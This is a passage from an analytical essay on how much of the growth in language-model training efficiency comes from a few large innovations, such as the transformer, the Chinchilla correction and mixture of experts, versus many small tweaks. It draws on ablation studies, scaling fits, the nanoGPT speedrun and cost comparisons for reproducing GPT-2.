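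Ho, Denain and colleagues designed their method partly to avoid this sort of bias. Models within a family share a recipe, so differences in their compute can't be a proxy for differences in their algorithms. The drawback is that the result depends on very few families.

### Why a smooth trend cannot settle the question

All these methods treat algorithmic progress as a residual, the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain. Cunningham and colleagues compare it to the Solow residual in economics, the growth in output that capital and labour don't explain. If capability equals algorithmic quality multiplied by compute, dividing capability by compute gives algorithmic quality. The result combines the effects of new architectures, better data, better tuning and more favourable ways of running the tests. Because it is a single number for each date, it can't show how much each change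 contributed.

The fitted formula also assumes that algorithms improve by the same percentage every year, so it would produce a steady rate even if most of the gain had come at once.

Algorithms could improve about 1,000-fold over ten years in two different ways. In the first history, a 1.4× improvement arrives every six months. In the second, a 1.4× improvement arrives only once a year, but a single 32× insight appears halfway through the decade. That insight has a log share of 50%, while no improvement in the first history has more than 5%. A straight line fitted to each history gives a doubling time of 12 months for the first and about 10 months for the second. Both fall within the 2024 study's interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

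Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress changed by letting it differ before and after a chosen year. Of the cutoffs they tried between 2016 and 2020, only the start of 2017 produced a large difference, with faster progress afterwards. The transformer appeared that year, but the researchers did not consider the result strong evidence of a speed-up, and they had too little data to detect smaller changes. This kind of test is designed to detect a lasting change in the rate, so it could easily miss a single jump.

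Averaging also hides jumps. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems on which commercial software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years. They attribute this regularity partly to combining many problems of different difficulty. An idea that makes the software much faster on only a few problems barely changes such an average.

Measured algorithmic progress may continue even after discovery has stopped. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. As long as A is larger than T, capability is T². Dividing by compute gives T, so if compute grows fivefold a year, algorithms appear to improve fivefold a year even if no one finds anything new. Forethought describes a milder version of this error, in which analysts mistake the growing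 benefit of one scale-dependent improvement for a series of separate improvements.

The 2024 data on 231 models are compatible with both a steady supply of tweaks that help equally at every scale and a few changes whose benefits grow with compute. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues let the scaling exponents change over time, the formula predicted the omitted models almost as well as their preferred version did.

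The trend provides at most the total gain from which to calculate log shares, and even that total is uncertain. An insight worth 10× has a log share of 23% if the total gain from 2014 to 2023 was 22,000×, but 40% if it was 340× and 12% if it was 100 million×. When Ho and colleagues used their data to estimate the gain from the transformer alone, the interval ran from 3.3× to 45.7×. They concluded that experiments are better suited to measuring individual innovations.

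## How much do small changes to training and architecture add up to?

Ablations revert one component at a time, so they can separate the effects of individual changes that a trend combines. Gundlach and colleagues tested five kinds of component in their small transformer: the activation function, normalisation, the encoding of each token's position, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters).

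The activation function is a simple non-linear step inside each layer. Without it, a stack of layers could compute no more than a single layer can.

| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, placement | After each block of the network | Before each block | 1.87× |
| Optimiser | SGD | AdamW, a version of Adam | 1.67× |
| Position encoding | Sine and cosine waves | Rotary | 1.44× |
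| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Normalisation, formula | Layer normalisation | RMSNorm, which skips one step | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root | Cosine | Under 1.05× |

Each of the six small changes gave a gain of less than 2×, but the three largest account for about 85% of the total gain, measured in logarithms.

The figures depend on the test. For rotary encoding, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimated a gain of 1.7×, while an earlier test by Stella Biderman and colleagues found between 1.1× and 1.3×. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens and expect the gain to change with length. The figures also depend on what a change is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues found almost no difference between three schedules that all lower the learning rate smoothly, but they did not test the sudden drops that had held back older image networks.

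### Why the separate gains don't multiply

Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components of a modern transformer together (the activation function, position encoding, normalisation and schedule) to test whether their efficiency gains multiply. This produced a model close to the 2017 transformer. If the gains found by reverting each component separately multiplied exactly, the modern version would be 3.55× more efficient than the reverted one, but the measured gain was 1.33×.

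They found a similar shortfall when they compared the modern transformer with an LSTM. The measured gain was 7.9×, but multiplying the separate improvements, including the switch from the LSTM to the early transformer, predicted 21.7×. The switch accounts for about 6× in both calculations, so nearly all of the discrepancy comes from the four small changes.

Overlap between the changes doesn't explain why the ablations overestimated their combined gain. If several changes fixed the same problem, reverting only one would do little harm, because the others would still fix it, and the ablations would underestimate the combined gain.

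It is more likely that the components of each recipe work best together. Moving only the normalisation back to its old place raised the compute requirement by a factor of 1.87, compared with 1.33 for reverting all four components. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, which might then run worse than the original Model T. Each ablation result includes the extra compute caused by mismatched components, so multiplying the results counts the effect of the mismatch several times. Someone who adds the new components to an old recipe one at a time may therefore also see little benefit until most of them are in place.

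The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though, because the 1.33× comes from scaling laws fitted to models of many sizes, while the separate ablations compared individual training runs. In a footnote, Gundlach and colleagues report that individual runs give 2.7× for the four changes together and 5.9× for the modern transformer over the LSTM. The 2.7× figure is much closer to the predicted 3.55×, and by that measure reversing all four changes does lose more efficiency than moving the normalisation alone.

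The four changes contribute little to the total on either figure. The 3,360× reconstruction uses the lower one, which makes them about 3.5% of the total on a log scale; 2.7× would make them about 11%. At the small scale of these experiments, the 7.9× gain over the LSTM and published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens combine to about 76×. That is far below the 22,000× estimated from the trend, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to improvements whose gains grow with compute.

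### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes closer than six ablations can to showing how much a long series of tweaks adds up to. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as they can. The starting point was AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2, which took 45 minutes in May 2024. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) forbid changes to the stream of training text, require enough repeated runs to rule out luck, and allow almost anything else.

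The table shows some of the larger steps, with the later ones from Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*.

| Record | Main changes | Speed-up over previous record |
|---|---|---|
| 31.4 minutes, June 2024 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 1.43× |
| 24.9 minutes, October 2024 | Muon, a new optimiser | 1.26× |
| 15.2 minutes, October 2024 | New activation function, extra normalisation, some layers start at zero | 1.47× |
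| 8.2 minutes, November 2024 | More shortcuts between layers, gradual start for the optimiser | 1.32× |
| 5.03 minutes, November 2024 | Faster attention code, much longer passages | 1.43× |
| 39.9 seconds, by October 2026 | A bundle of at least six changes | 1.69× |
| 6.7 seconds, October 2026 | Hints from a table of common phrases | 5.95× |

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, used an AI coding assistant to help sort these records by how obvious the idea behind each one was. Shallow and moderate changes, such as upgrading a software library or adjusting a schedule, together gave a speed-up of about 21×, or 89% of the total on a log scale. Deeper ideas gave the remaining factor of about 1.5×. None of the 77 records gave a speed-up of more than 1.47×, or 11% of the total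 on the same scale.

Later records brought even smaller gains. Between January 2025 and the two large jumps at the end of the table, contestants set more than seventy records that together made training about 3.2 times faster. Each record cut the time by about 1.6% on average, and the largest cut it by 8%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes from this period, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds. Ten changed the model or its training and saved about 19 seconds in total, and the other six were engineering improvements that saved about nine seconds.

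Much of the 31× came from applying research that already existed. METR attributes 6.7× to techniques that contestants took from papers or software libraries, 3.0× to ones they adapted, and 1.6× to ones they invented. Only one of the first twenty records, the one that introduced Muon, came from an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. The 31× gain in 22 months is therefore a poor measure of the rate of discovery. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, instead counts from GPT-2's release in 2019 and finds a gain of about 1.6× a year.

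The contest measures time, which better code can reduce without improving the algorithm. But Gundlach estimates that nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations, and that faster execution contributed only about 1.1×. Karpathy's starting code already ran efficiently, so there was little to gain from running operations faster.

### One idea against seventy tweaks

In the autumn of 2026, Herman Brunborg reported a speedrun time of 6.7 seconds, down from 39.9, using one main idea. This gain of almost 6× was larger than the 5.4× from all the earlier records since January 2025 combined. On a log scale, it accounts for 30% of the total speed-up since May 2024, which is now about 400×. Before this result, the speedrun looked like excellent evidence for progress through many small changes.

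The method uses the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle while the H100s worked, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text, recording which tokens followed each short sequence. During training, the model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. Brunborg cites passages from *Moby-Dick* and the Book of Revelation that appear only one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. The hints reduce a model's loss on such passages from between 3.4 and 4.6 to below 0.2. Most of the overall benefit, though, comes from ordinary phrases, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

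This may not matter much outside the contest. The record-holding model in early 2025 trained on only 0.73 billion tokens, so a table built from fifty times as much text can supply much that such a model has no time to learn. A large model trained on all of that text would probably learn many of the same phrases. Counting which words follow which is also a very old way to predict text. Under the definition used here, the table would count as a deep insight only if it helped in larger training runs or led to further improvements. Still, it shows that larger gains were possible even after a long run of 1% gains.

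The same question of scale applies to the earlier records. Jordan accepts that some of the tricks probably won't work in larger models, but reports a test with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times the usual size. The October 2024 recipe matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts, for $233 instead of $576. That is a gain of about 2.5×, compared with roughly 3.5× in the small model at the time, so most of the improvement, measured in logarithms, carried over to the larger model.

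### How much is a better optimiser worth?

Muon is the speedrun's best-known invention. METR calls it a breakthrough, and the developers of large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 have adopted it. Like other optimisers, it starts from a table G of proposed changes to one table of the network's parameters, averaged over recent training steps. Any such table can be written as

G = U S Vᵀ

where U and V describe a set of independent directions and S gives the size of the change along each one. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ. Dropping S makes the step about equally large in every direction, so a few strong directions no longer dominate. Computing U and V exactly would take too long, but five rounds of matrix multiplication give a good enough approximation.

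Estimates of Muon's benefit vary. The first Muon record was 1.26× faster than the previous one. Two later records refined the method and spread its work across the chips, bringing the combined speedup from the three to about 1.6×. Jordan, who helped invent Muon, says it needs about 1.5× less training text than Adam and adds under 2% to the running time. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates the gain at about 2×.

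A new optimiser can look good just because its inventors tuned the old one less carefully. A contest offers some protection against this, since anyone who could make Adam equally fast could claim the record. But the protection was weak at first, because Jordan had also set the AdamW record that Muon beat.

Comparisons between SGD and Adam show how much tuning can matter. Researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse for training transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto that found only a very small gap with the right settings. Gundlach and colleagues used that paper's recommended settings in their ablation, and AdamW still performed much better. The measured gain from an optimiser therefore depends partly on how thoroughly researchers have tuned its rival, and nobody can be sure they have found the best settings.

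### GPT-2 for $73

Karpathy's nanochat, a small open-source system for training a chatbot, shows the combined effect of the tweaks and everything else that has changed since GPT-2. OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, for about $43,000. Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2026), reported that nanochat could beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests, after about three hours on a machine with eight H100s, for about $73. The price had therefore fallen roughly 600× in seven years, or 2.5× a year. Many of nanochat's latest improvements came from the speedrun.

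Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests how the 600× might break down in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

| Source of saving | Factor | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Software optimised for the hardware | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better training data | 8× | 33% |

The factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes already knew the total, so the match doesn't show that the split is right. Byrnes offers the split as a guess that "might be something like" the truth. Only the hardware factor has an outside source, Epoch AI's estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows by 30% a year, which compounds to about 6.3× over seven years.

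A separate calculation in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* suggests rather different factors. It starts from Karpathy's $672 reproduction of the largest GPT-2 in 2024. Gundlach estimates that hardware had become about 10× cheaper per operation since 2019. The reproduction also needed about 3× fewer operations because it used better text and made fewer passes through it. Together, these factors would reduce the original $43,000 cost to about $1,400, and better use of the chips would account for the remaining factor of about 2.1.

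The cost fell by a further factor of about 9, from $672 to nanochat's $73. This factor combines better learning algorithms with any changes in data, software and rental prices between 2024 and 2026. It accounts for about 35% of the total reduction on a log scale, so on these figures learning algorithms could have contributed somewhat more than the 5× in Byrnes's split, or much less. The comparison is rough because the two reproductions used different tests. Gundlach also warns that the prices and the number of passes could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

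The software factor is easier to check. A commenter on Byrnes's essay collected figures for the share of peak chip speed that large training runs achieved. The share was 30% on a single chip in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in runs on thousands of chips from 2022 to 2025. That is a gain of less than 2×, and much of the engineering went into preventing losses as developers connected more chips. A factor of 2.5× is therefore plausible for nanochat, which runs on one machine, but it can't keep growing because no chip can exceed its peak speed.

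### Have small changes added up to less than 10× since 2018?

Byrnes also estimates that, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla's correction of its settings, better learning algorithms have made training less than 10× more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes allows 3× for mixture of experts, less than 1.5× for the activation function, normalisation, position encoding, schedule and tokeniser together, and 2× for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues didn't study, which multiply to less than 9×.

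The estimate covers only the learning algorithm, not better data, methods for handling long passages, or post-training, all of which Byrnes considers important. Byrnes has no experience training language models and raised the estimate from 3–5× after readers objected to the first version of the essay. The 1.5× allowance is based on the lower of the two measurements of the combined gain. Using the 2.7× from individual training runs would raise the total to about 16×.

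One commenter argued that the estimate leaves out far too much, because Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested six innovations and the field has produced more than forty. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, for example, use new ways of storing attention data, balancing the work in a mixture of experts, and predicting several tokens at once. Gundlach replied that the study covered only the period up to the first half of 2023, before several of these techniques appeared. The number of omitted techniques also doesn't show how large their effect is, especially if gains from separate changes combine as poorly as the ablations suggest.

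The commenter also compares three published model families, each trained at several sizes with a fixed recipe. Gopher (2021) matched the HellaSwag scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia (both 2023) with roughly 10× less compute, even though it predated the Chinchilla correction. The commenter found no technique in the Gopher paper to explain the difference. If unremarkable choices of settings can produce a tenfold gap, a list of named innovations will leave out much of what makes a recipe good.

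Byrnes answered that differences in training text could explain the tenfold gap. Gopher's developers had about 20 times more text from books than the other two teams, and far more news. Hidden settings that worked better could also explain the gap, but Byrnes thinks data is the likelier cause because the earliest of the three families did best. Nobody has settled the matter by retraining the three recipes on the same text, so the gap can't be used to measure the effect of small algorithmic changes.

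Byrnes takes the modest total as evidence that researchers soon come close to the best efficiency a design allows, and that thousands of person-years of work would not uncover improvements worth several orders of magnitude. The speedrun only partly fits this view. Its first twenty records mostly updated a 2019 design, and progress then slowed to about 1% per record, as Byrnes's view would predict. But contestants kept finding gains of that size for more than a year and a half, and then made the two largest improvements since 2024.

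## How much of the gain comes from the transformer and other changes that grow with scale?

Because the gains in small models fell far short of the historical trend, Gundlach and colleagues looked for improvements that help more in larger training runs. They found two, the switch from the LSTM to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. In their reconstruction, the two together account for 88% of the gain up to 2023, measured on a log scale, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. In an earlier study of the same period, the transformer accounted for only about a fifth.

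### How a steeper scaling law makes the gain grow

Suppose the reducible loss is a × C^(−α) for the old method and a′ × C^(−α′) for the new one. To find the gain, set the two losses equal, with C as the compute the old method uses and C′ as the compute the new one needs to match it:

a × C^(−α) = a′ × C′^(−α′)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by the result gives the gain:

f(C) = C / C′ = (a / a′)^(1/α′) × C^(1 − α/α′)

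If the two scaling exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new exponent is larger, the gain keeps growing with scale as long as both scaling laws hold. With α/α′ = 0.8, for example, the gain grows as C^0.2, so a new method that is 10× more efficient at 10^17 FLOP is 100× more efficient at 10^22 FLOP, even though the method itself is unchanged.

An analyst can also fix the new method's compute instead of the old one's. The gain then grows as C′^(α′/α − 1), which in this example is C′^0.25, so a run of 10^22 FLOP with the new method is worth 316 times as much compute with the old one. The figure of 100 is also correct, but it measures how much compute the new method could have saved on an old run of the same size. Over a long extrapolation, the two figures can differ by a factor of ten.

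### The LSTM and the transformer compared

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11.2 million, using a range of widths for each. The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. They trained every model on C4, a large collection of web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate at four or more sizes, used the trend to set it at the others, and spent equal effort on each design. They then subtracted the irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each amount of compute.

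The scaling exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. On these fits, the LSTM needs 7.9 times more compute than the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times more to reach 4.4.

Later refinements hardly changed the slope of the scaling law. A transformer with four components returned to their older versions scaled almost as well as the modern one, and so did a transformer trained with SGD instead of AdamW. Of the changes tested, only the switch from recurrence to attention made the scaling law clearly steeper.

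Extending the trend gives the early transformer a gain over the LSTM of about 77× at the compute typical of 2017 and 352× at the compute typical of 2023.

The study's estimate of the total gain fell from 6,930× in the first version to 3,360× in the revision of November 2026. The conference abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still has the earlier figure. The whole difference comes from the transformer step, which fell from 725× to 352×. In both versions, the Chinchilla correction contributes 3.7× and the remaining changes about 2.6×.

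The gains at small scale rose slightly in the revision, from 6.28× to 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and from 26× to 29× at 4.4. The new curves therefore start further apart and separate more slowly. This suggests that the researchers refitted the curves, and a small change in slope is enough to explain the drop. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.070 instead of 0.067, the modern transformer's extrapolated advantage at 2023 compute would fall by more than half. The transformer's log share is much less sensitive, and fell from 74% in the first version to 72% in the revision.

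### What the Chinchilla correction adds

The estimate for the Chinchilla correction comes from a calculation, not from training runs. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the Chinchilla paper's formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens is correct:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

They then compared two developers with equal compute. One divides it to minimise this loss, and the other follows the rule from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which researchers often call Kaplan scaling after the paper's first author. Under that rule, large models get too little training text, so the last term of the formula falls too slowly.

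By their formula, the gain is about 2.6× at 10^16 FLOP, falls to almost nothing at 10^19, then rises to 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 (the compute they use for 2023) and about 18× at 10^24. It therefore doesn't follow a simple power law. The old rule was nearly right in the range where its inventors had tested it, which helps to explain why the error lasted two years.

These figures probably overstate the correction's practical benefit, because developers did not follow the old rule exactly. With the compute DeepMind used for Gopher, following the rule would have meant a model about 2.6 times as large, trained on well under half as much text. By the same loss formula, the correction would have cut the compute needed to match Gopher by a factor of about 4, compared with about 13 for a model that followed the rule. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 2× to 4× for the largest models of early 2024.

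### Why an earlier study gave the transformer only a fifth

Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution by adding one term to the formula they had fitted to 231 published models. The term multiplies the reducible loss of every transformer by the same constant. In the March 2024 preprint, the best fit lowered this loss by 4.6%, equivalent to using 7.2× as much compute. That is 20% of the total gain of about 20,000×, measured on a log scale. In the conference version, the reduction was 5.4% and the equivalent compute gain was 9.6× (90% interval: 4.3× to 34.5×), which raised the share to 23%.

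A constant percentage reduction leaves the slope of the scaling law unchanged, so this method can't detect a gain that grows strongly with compute. In the preprint, the transformer's gain is 6.6× at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2× at 10^25. With the exponents Gundlach and colleagues measured, the same thousandfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by between 7 and 15. The extra benefit has to appear elsewhere in the fitted formula, and much of it is probably counted in the general yearly trend, because compute also rose year after year.

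The two studies also compare the transformer with different models. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM, while the 127 models without a transformer in the 2024 data include recurrent networks with years of refinements. Comparing against these stronger models makes the transformer's advantage look smaller in the 2024 data.

Gundlach and colleagues report that the 2024 study attributed a 60× gain to the transformer, but neither version of the study makes that estimate. The figure probably comes from Hernandez and Brown's 61× gain for translation, which both versions mention. The 61× figure is still a useful check on the extrapolation to 2017, though it includes the effects of everything else that had changed in three years.

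| Source | Comparison | Gain from the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Modern transformer and plain LSTM, at a loss of 5.3 | 7.9× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same, at a loss of 4.4 | 29× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Extrapolated to 2017 compute | 77× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Early transformer, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 352× |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation systems from 2014 and 2017 | 61× |
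| Ho and colleagues, preprint | Published models, same gain at nearly every scale | 7.2× |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | The same | 9.6× |

Much of the disagreement disappears when each figure is matched to the scale it applies to. The 2024 estimates are close to the gain in the smallest experiments. The experiments are a better guide to the transformer's value in large training runs, because they allow scaling slopes to differ between architectures.

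### A survey of advances that need large amounts of compute

In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion from a survey of published models. Josephson followed several families of models from 2017 onwards and sorted the advances they used into "compute-dependent" ones, which help only in large training runs, and "compute-independent" ones, which already help in small runs and may help more as the runs grow.

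Josephson and colleagues then tested some of the advances on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, all compute-independent, together gave a gain of about 3.5×. They estimated that the transformer gives a gain of 10× to 50× at large scale. Josephson suggests that compute-dependent advances account for "perhaps ~99%" of the cumulative gain, but this seems to compare the multipliers directly rather than their logarithms. If the total included only the transformer and the three smaller advances, the transformer's log share would be between 65% and 76%. The abstract of *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, the paper behind the post, is also more cautious, and credits "a large portion" of the gains to compute-independent advances.

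The survey's categories don't fit the later measurements well. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer was already several times more efficient than the LSTM at about 10^15 FLOP, and that its lead grew from there. By Josephson's definition, that makes the transformer compute-independent. The survey also relied on tests at one size and on which models had adopted each advance, so it couldn't measure how any gain changed with scale. Nearly all the compute-dependent advances it found were the transformer or designs derived from it. The survey is therefore weak support for a general rule that big advances need a lot of compute, though it also places the transformer far above the other advances.

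### Does the gain from mixture of experts grow too?

Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain from mixture of experts as constant and at most 2×, based on studies mostly from before 2025. More recent work suggests the gain is larger and grows with compute.

The most thorough evidence comes from *Towards Greater Leverage*, for which Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. They compared mixtures of experts with dense models, which run all their parameters for every token. Their measure, "efficiency leverage", is the same as the compute-equivalent gain.

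In experiments of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the gain grew when models ran a smaller fraction of their experts for each token and when training compute increased. Results were best when a layer contained many small experts, though not too many. From these results, Tian and colleagues predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP for a model that runs about 3% of its experts at a time. On their fitted formula, each tenfold increase in compute raises such a model's gain by about a quarter. The same increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's gain over the LSTM.

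They checked the prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. One was a mixture with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active for each token, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. The mixture did slightly better across a set of tests with about a seventh of the compute. This is good evidence that the gain can reach 7×, but the evidence that it grows with scale is weaker, because it depends on a trend over two orders of magnitude and one larger comparison.

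Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, also found that the advantage over dense models widens with model size and training budget. They note in the conference version that their conclusion contradicts a 2022 study by Aidan Clark and colleagues. Forethought takes a gain of 20× at 10^20 FLOP from their work, far more than Tian and colleagues found even at a hundred times that compute.

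Mixture of experts can hurt performance at small scale. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found that mixtures with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense models when both trained on 200 million tokens, the amount the Chinchilla rule recommends, but did better with 4 billion tokens. By the usual approximation, the extra tokens raised the compute from about 10^16 to 2.4 × 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues tested components with even less compute than the lower figure, so a mixture of experts might well have looked like a failure in their tests.

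DeepSeek-V3 shows what the design can do in practice, although its developers also changed the attention mechanism and used less precise arithmetic. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. Meta's dense Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.8 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100.

Theory gives a reason to doubt that the gain grows indefinitely. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) finds the same scaling exponents for mixtures as for dense models when a mixture's size is measured by its active parameters. Under this theory, adding experts mainly changes the constants, and choosing between experts adds an overhead that determines when a mixture overtakes a dense model. The theory and the experiments could both be right if that overhead matters less as training runs grow, in which case the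 gain would rise for a while and then level off.

If mixture of experts is worth 7× instead of 2×, the total gain in the reconstruction rises from 3,360× to about 11,800×. The combined log share of the three advances that grow with scale would then be 97%, but the transformer's own share would fall from 72% to 63%. Progress can therefore depend more on scale while being less concentrated in one insight. The larger gain from mixture of experts also owes a lot to researchers refining an old idea by learning how many experts to use, how small to make them and how many to run at once. That work looks more like a series of small changes than a single deep insight.

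### The same models can show fast progress or none

When gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a developer who trains a modern transformer with mixture of experts every year and changes only the amount of compute. They assume compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the trend among notable models.

Although this developer has discovered nothing, its algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the gain over the LSTM grows with compute. They show no improvement when compared with a dense transformer, because the reconstruction treats the gain from mixture of experts as a constant 2×.

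The figure of zero depends on that gain being constant. Under the formula from Tian and colleagues, the same series of models would show progress of about 16% a year against dense transformers, still without any new ideas.

The LSTM is the right reference for measuring how much better today's methods are than those of 2012, but measuring how quickly today's methods are improving calls for a current transformer. Forecasters make a mistake when they take a rate measured against the LSTM and project it forward as if it were the rate of discovery.

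Using figures from the first version of the study, Forethought compares a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 with a gain of 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. This gap matters for any forecast of research with a fixed stock of chips. Most of the 155× also comes from the transformer.

If growing compute produced much of the smooth historical trend in this way, the trend could have come from a few deep insights, as Yudkowsky argues, even though it seems to favour Hanson's view that there were many small ones.

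### How far can the experiments be trusted?

The largest step in the argument is the extrapolation to 2023 levels of compute. The biggest transformer in the scaling experiments took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, and the biggest LSTM about 3 × 10^16, by the usual approximation. The compute that Gundlach and colleagues use for 2023 is 65,000 times what that transformer took and more than 400,000 times what the LSTM took. Even the 29× gain at a loss of 4.4 seems to be partly an extrapolation, since the fitted curve implies that an LSTM would need about 10^18 FLOP to reach that loss.

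The frontier in 2023 was well above 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, since Chinchilla had already used about 45 times that much in 2022. If the trend continues to such scales, the transformer's gain in the largest runs was well above 352×. Nobody is likely to test this directly, because it would require training an LSTM with that much compute.

Here too, the result depends on which model's compute is held fixed. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fitted curves give the modern transformer an advantage of about 400× over the LSTM if that is the LSTM's compute, and about 4,200× if it is the transformer's. The published parts of the reconstruction multiply to about 1,700× for the same comparison, which is too high if the LSTM's compute is fixed, so they appear to refer to the transformer's. With the LSTM's compute fixed instead, the early transformer's gain would be closer to 80× and its log share about 66%.

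Another weakness is that the experiments include only one LSTM design. It has a single layer at every size because the researchers found that a second layer made it noticeably worse at both ends of their range. But a developer with 2023 compute would surely have tried deeper versions, with residual connections and perhaps attention. The study also leaves out LSTM variants from after 2018. Such changes might have made the LSTM's scaling law steeper, although earlier research found that few variants of the basic design helped much.

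The training passages were only 128 tokens long, which probably has the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues point out that the transformer's advantage may be larger with passages of more than 1,000 tokens. However, the LSTM had another handicap, because each parameter update took account of only 32 tokens at a time.

Tuning is harder to judge. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 agrees with a careful study by Tomer Porian and colleagues, who found values between 0.092 and 0.106 with similar data and the same way of splitting text into tokens. The LSTM's exponent has no such check. Gundlach and colleagues found that turning off dropout, which earlier LSTM developers had relied on, lowered the loss of one small model from 6.5 to 5.9. Other settings carried over from earlier work may still be hurting the LSTM's performance, and a change that helped only larger models would alter the slope.

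The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Ho and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which recurrent networks also scaled differently from transformers, and they note that LSTMs can be more efficient at small scale.

In a sensitivity analysis in their appendix, Gundlach and colleagues put the total between 485× and 35,860× under one set of assumptions, and between 17× and 2.16 million× under a wider set. The table shows how the log shares change if all of that variation comes from the transformer step. It also shows the effect of adding their rough estimates for better training data (3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6×), which the main reconstruction leaves out.

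| Assumption | Total gain | Transformer's log share | Transformer and Chinchilla together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main reconstruction | 3,360× | 72% | 88% |
| First version of the study | 6,930× | 74% | 89% |
| Better data and tokenisation included | About 16,000× | 61% | 74% |
| Mixture of experts worth 7× | About 11,800× | 63% | 77% |
| Narrower range, low end | 485× | 64% | 85% |
| Narrower range, high end | 35,860× | 78% | 91% |
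| Wider range, low end | 17× | 20% | 67% |
| Wider range, high end | 2.16 million× | 85% | 93% |

Including data and tokenisation brings the total close to the 22,000× from the historical trend. That agreement is encouraging, but both totals are too uncertain for it to be strong evidence.

The transformer accounts for more than 60% of the gain in pretraining efficiency in all but one of these cases. The exception is the low end of the wider range, where its gain at 2023 compute would be only about 1.8×. The early transformer was already about six times more efficient than the LSTM in the smallest experiments, so a gain of 1.8× would require its advantage to shrink as training runs grew. The experiments found that the advantage increased with scale.

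## How much of the progress comes from data and post-training?

Gundlach and colleagues measured progress by loss on one fixed collection of text, so their main reconstruction captures almost none of the gains from better training text. It also stops in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Epoch AI's 2026 review gives a reason to think these omissions are large. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training efficiency improved 10× a year, the review's best guess, it would have risen about a million-fold in that time. Yet both models are transformers, and the differences between their designs look too modest to explain so large a gain.

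According to the review, AI researcher Beren Millidge makes the best case that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Millidge argued in August 2025 that developers had moved from barely sorted web pages to heavily processed and often artificial text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They filter web pages, have models write new text, train small models to imitate large ones, and pay experts for questions and worked answers.

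### Filtering web text

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that includes a lot of spam and repetition. Some filters apply simple rules, such as rejecting pages with fewer than two common English words. Others use a small classifier trained to tell good pages from ordinary ones.

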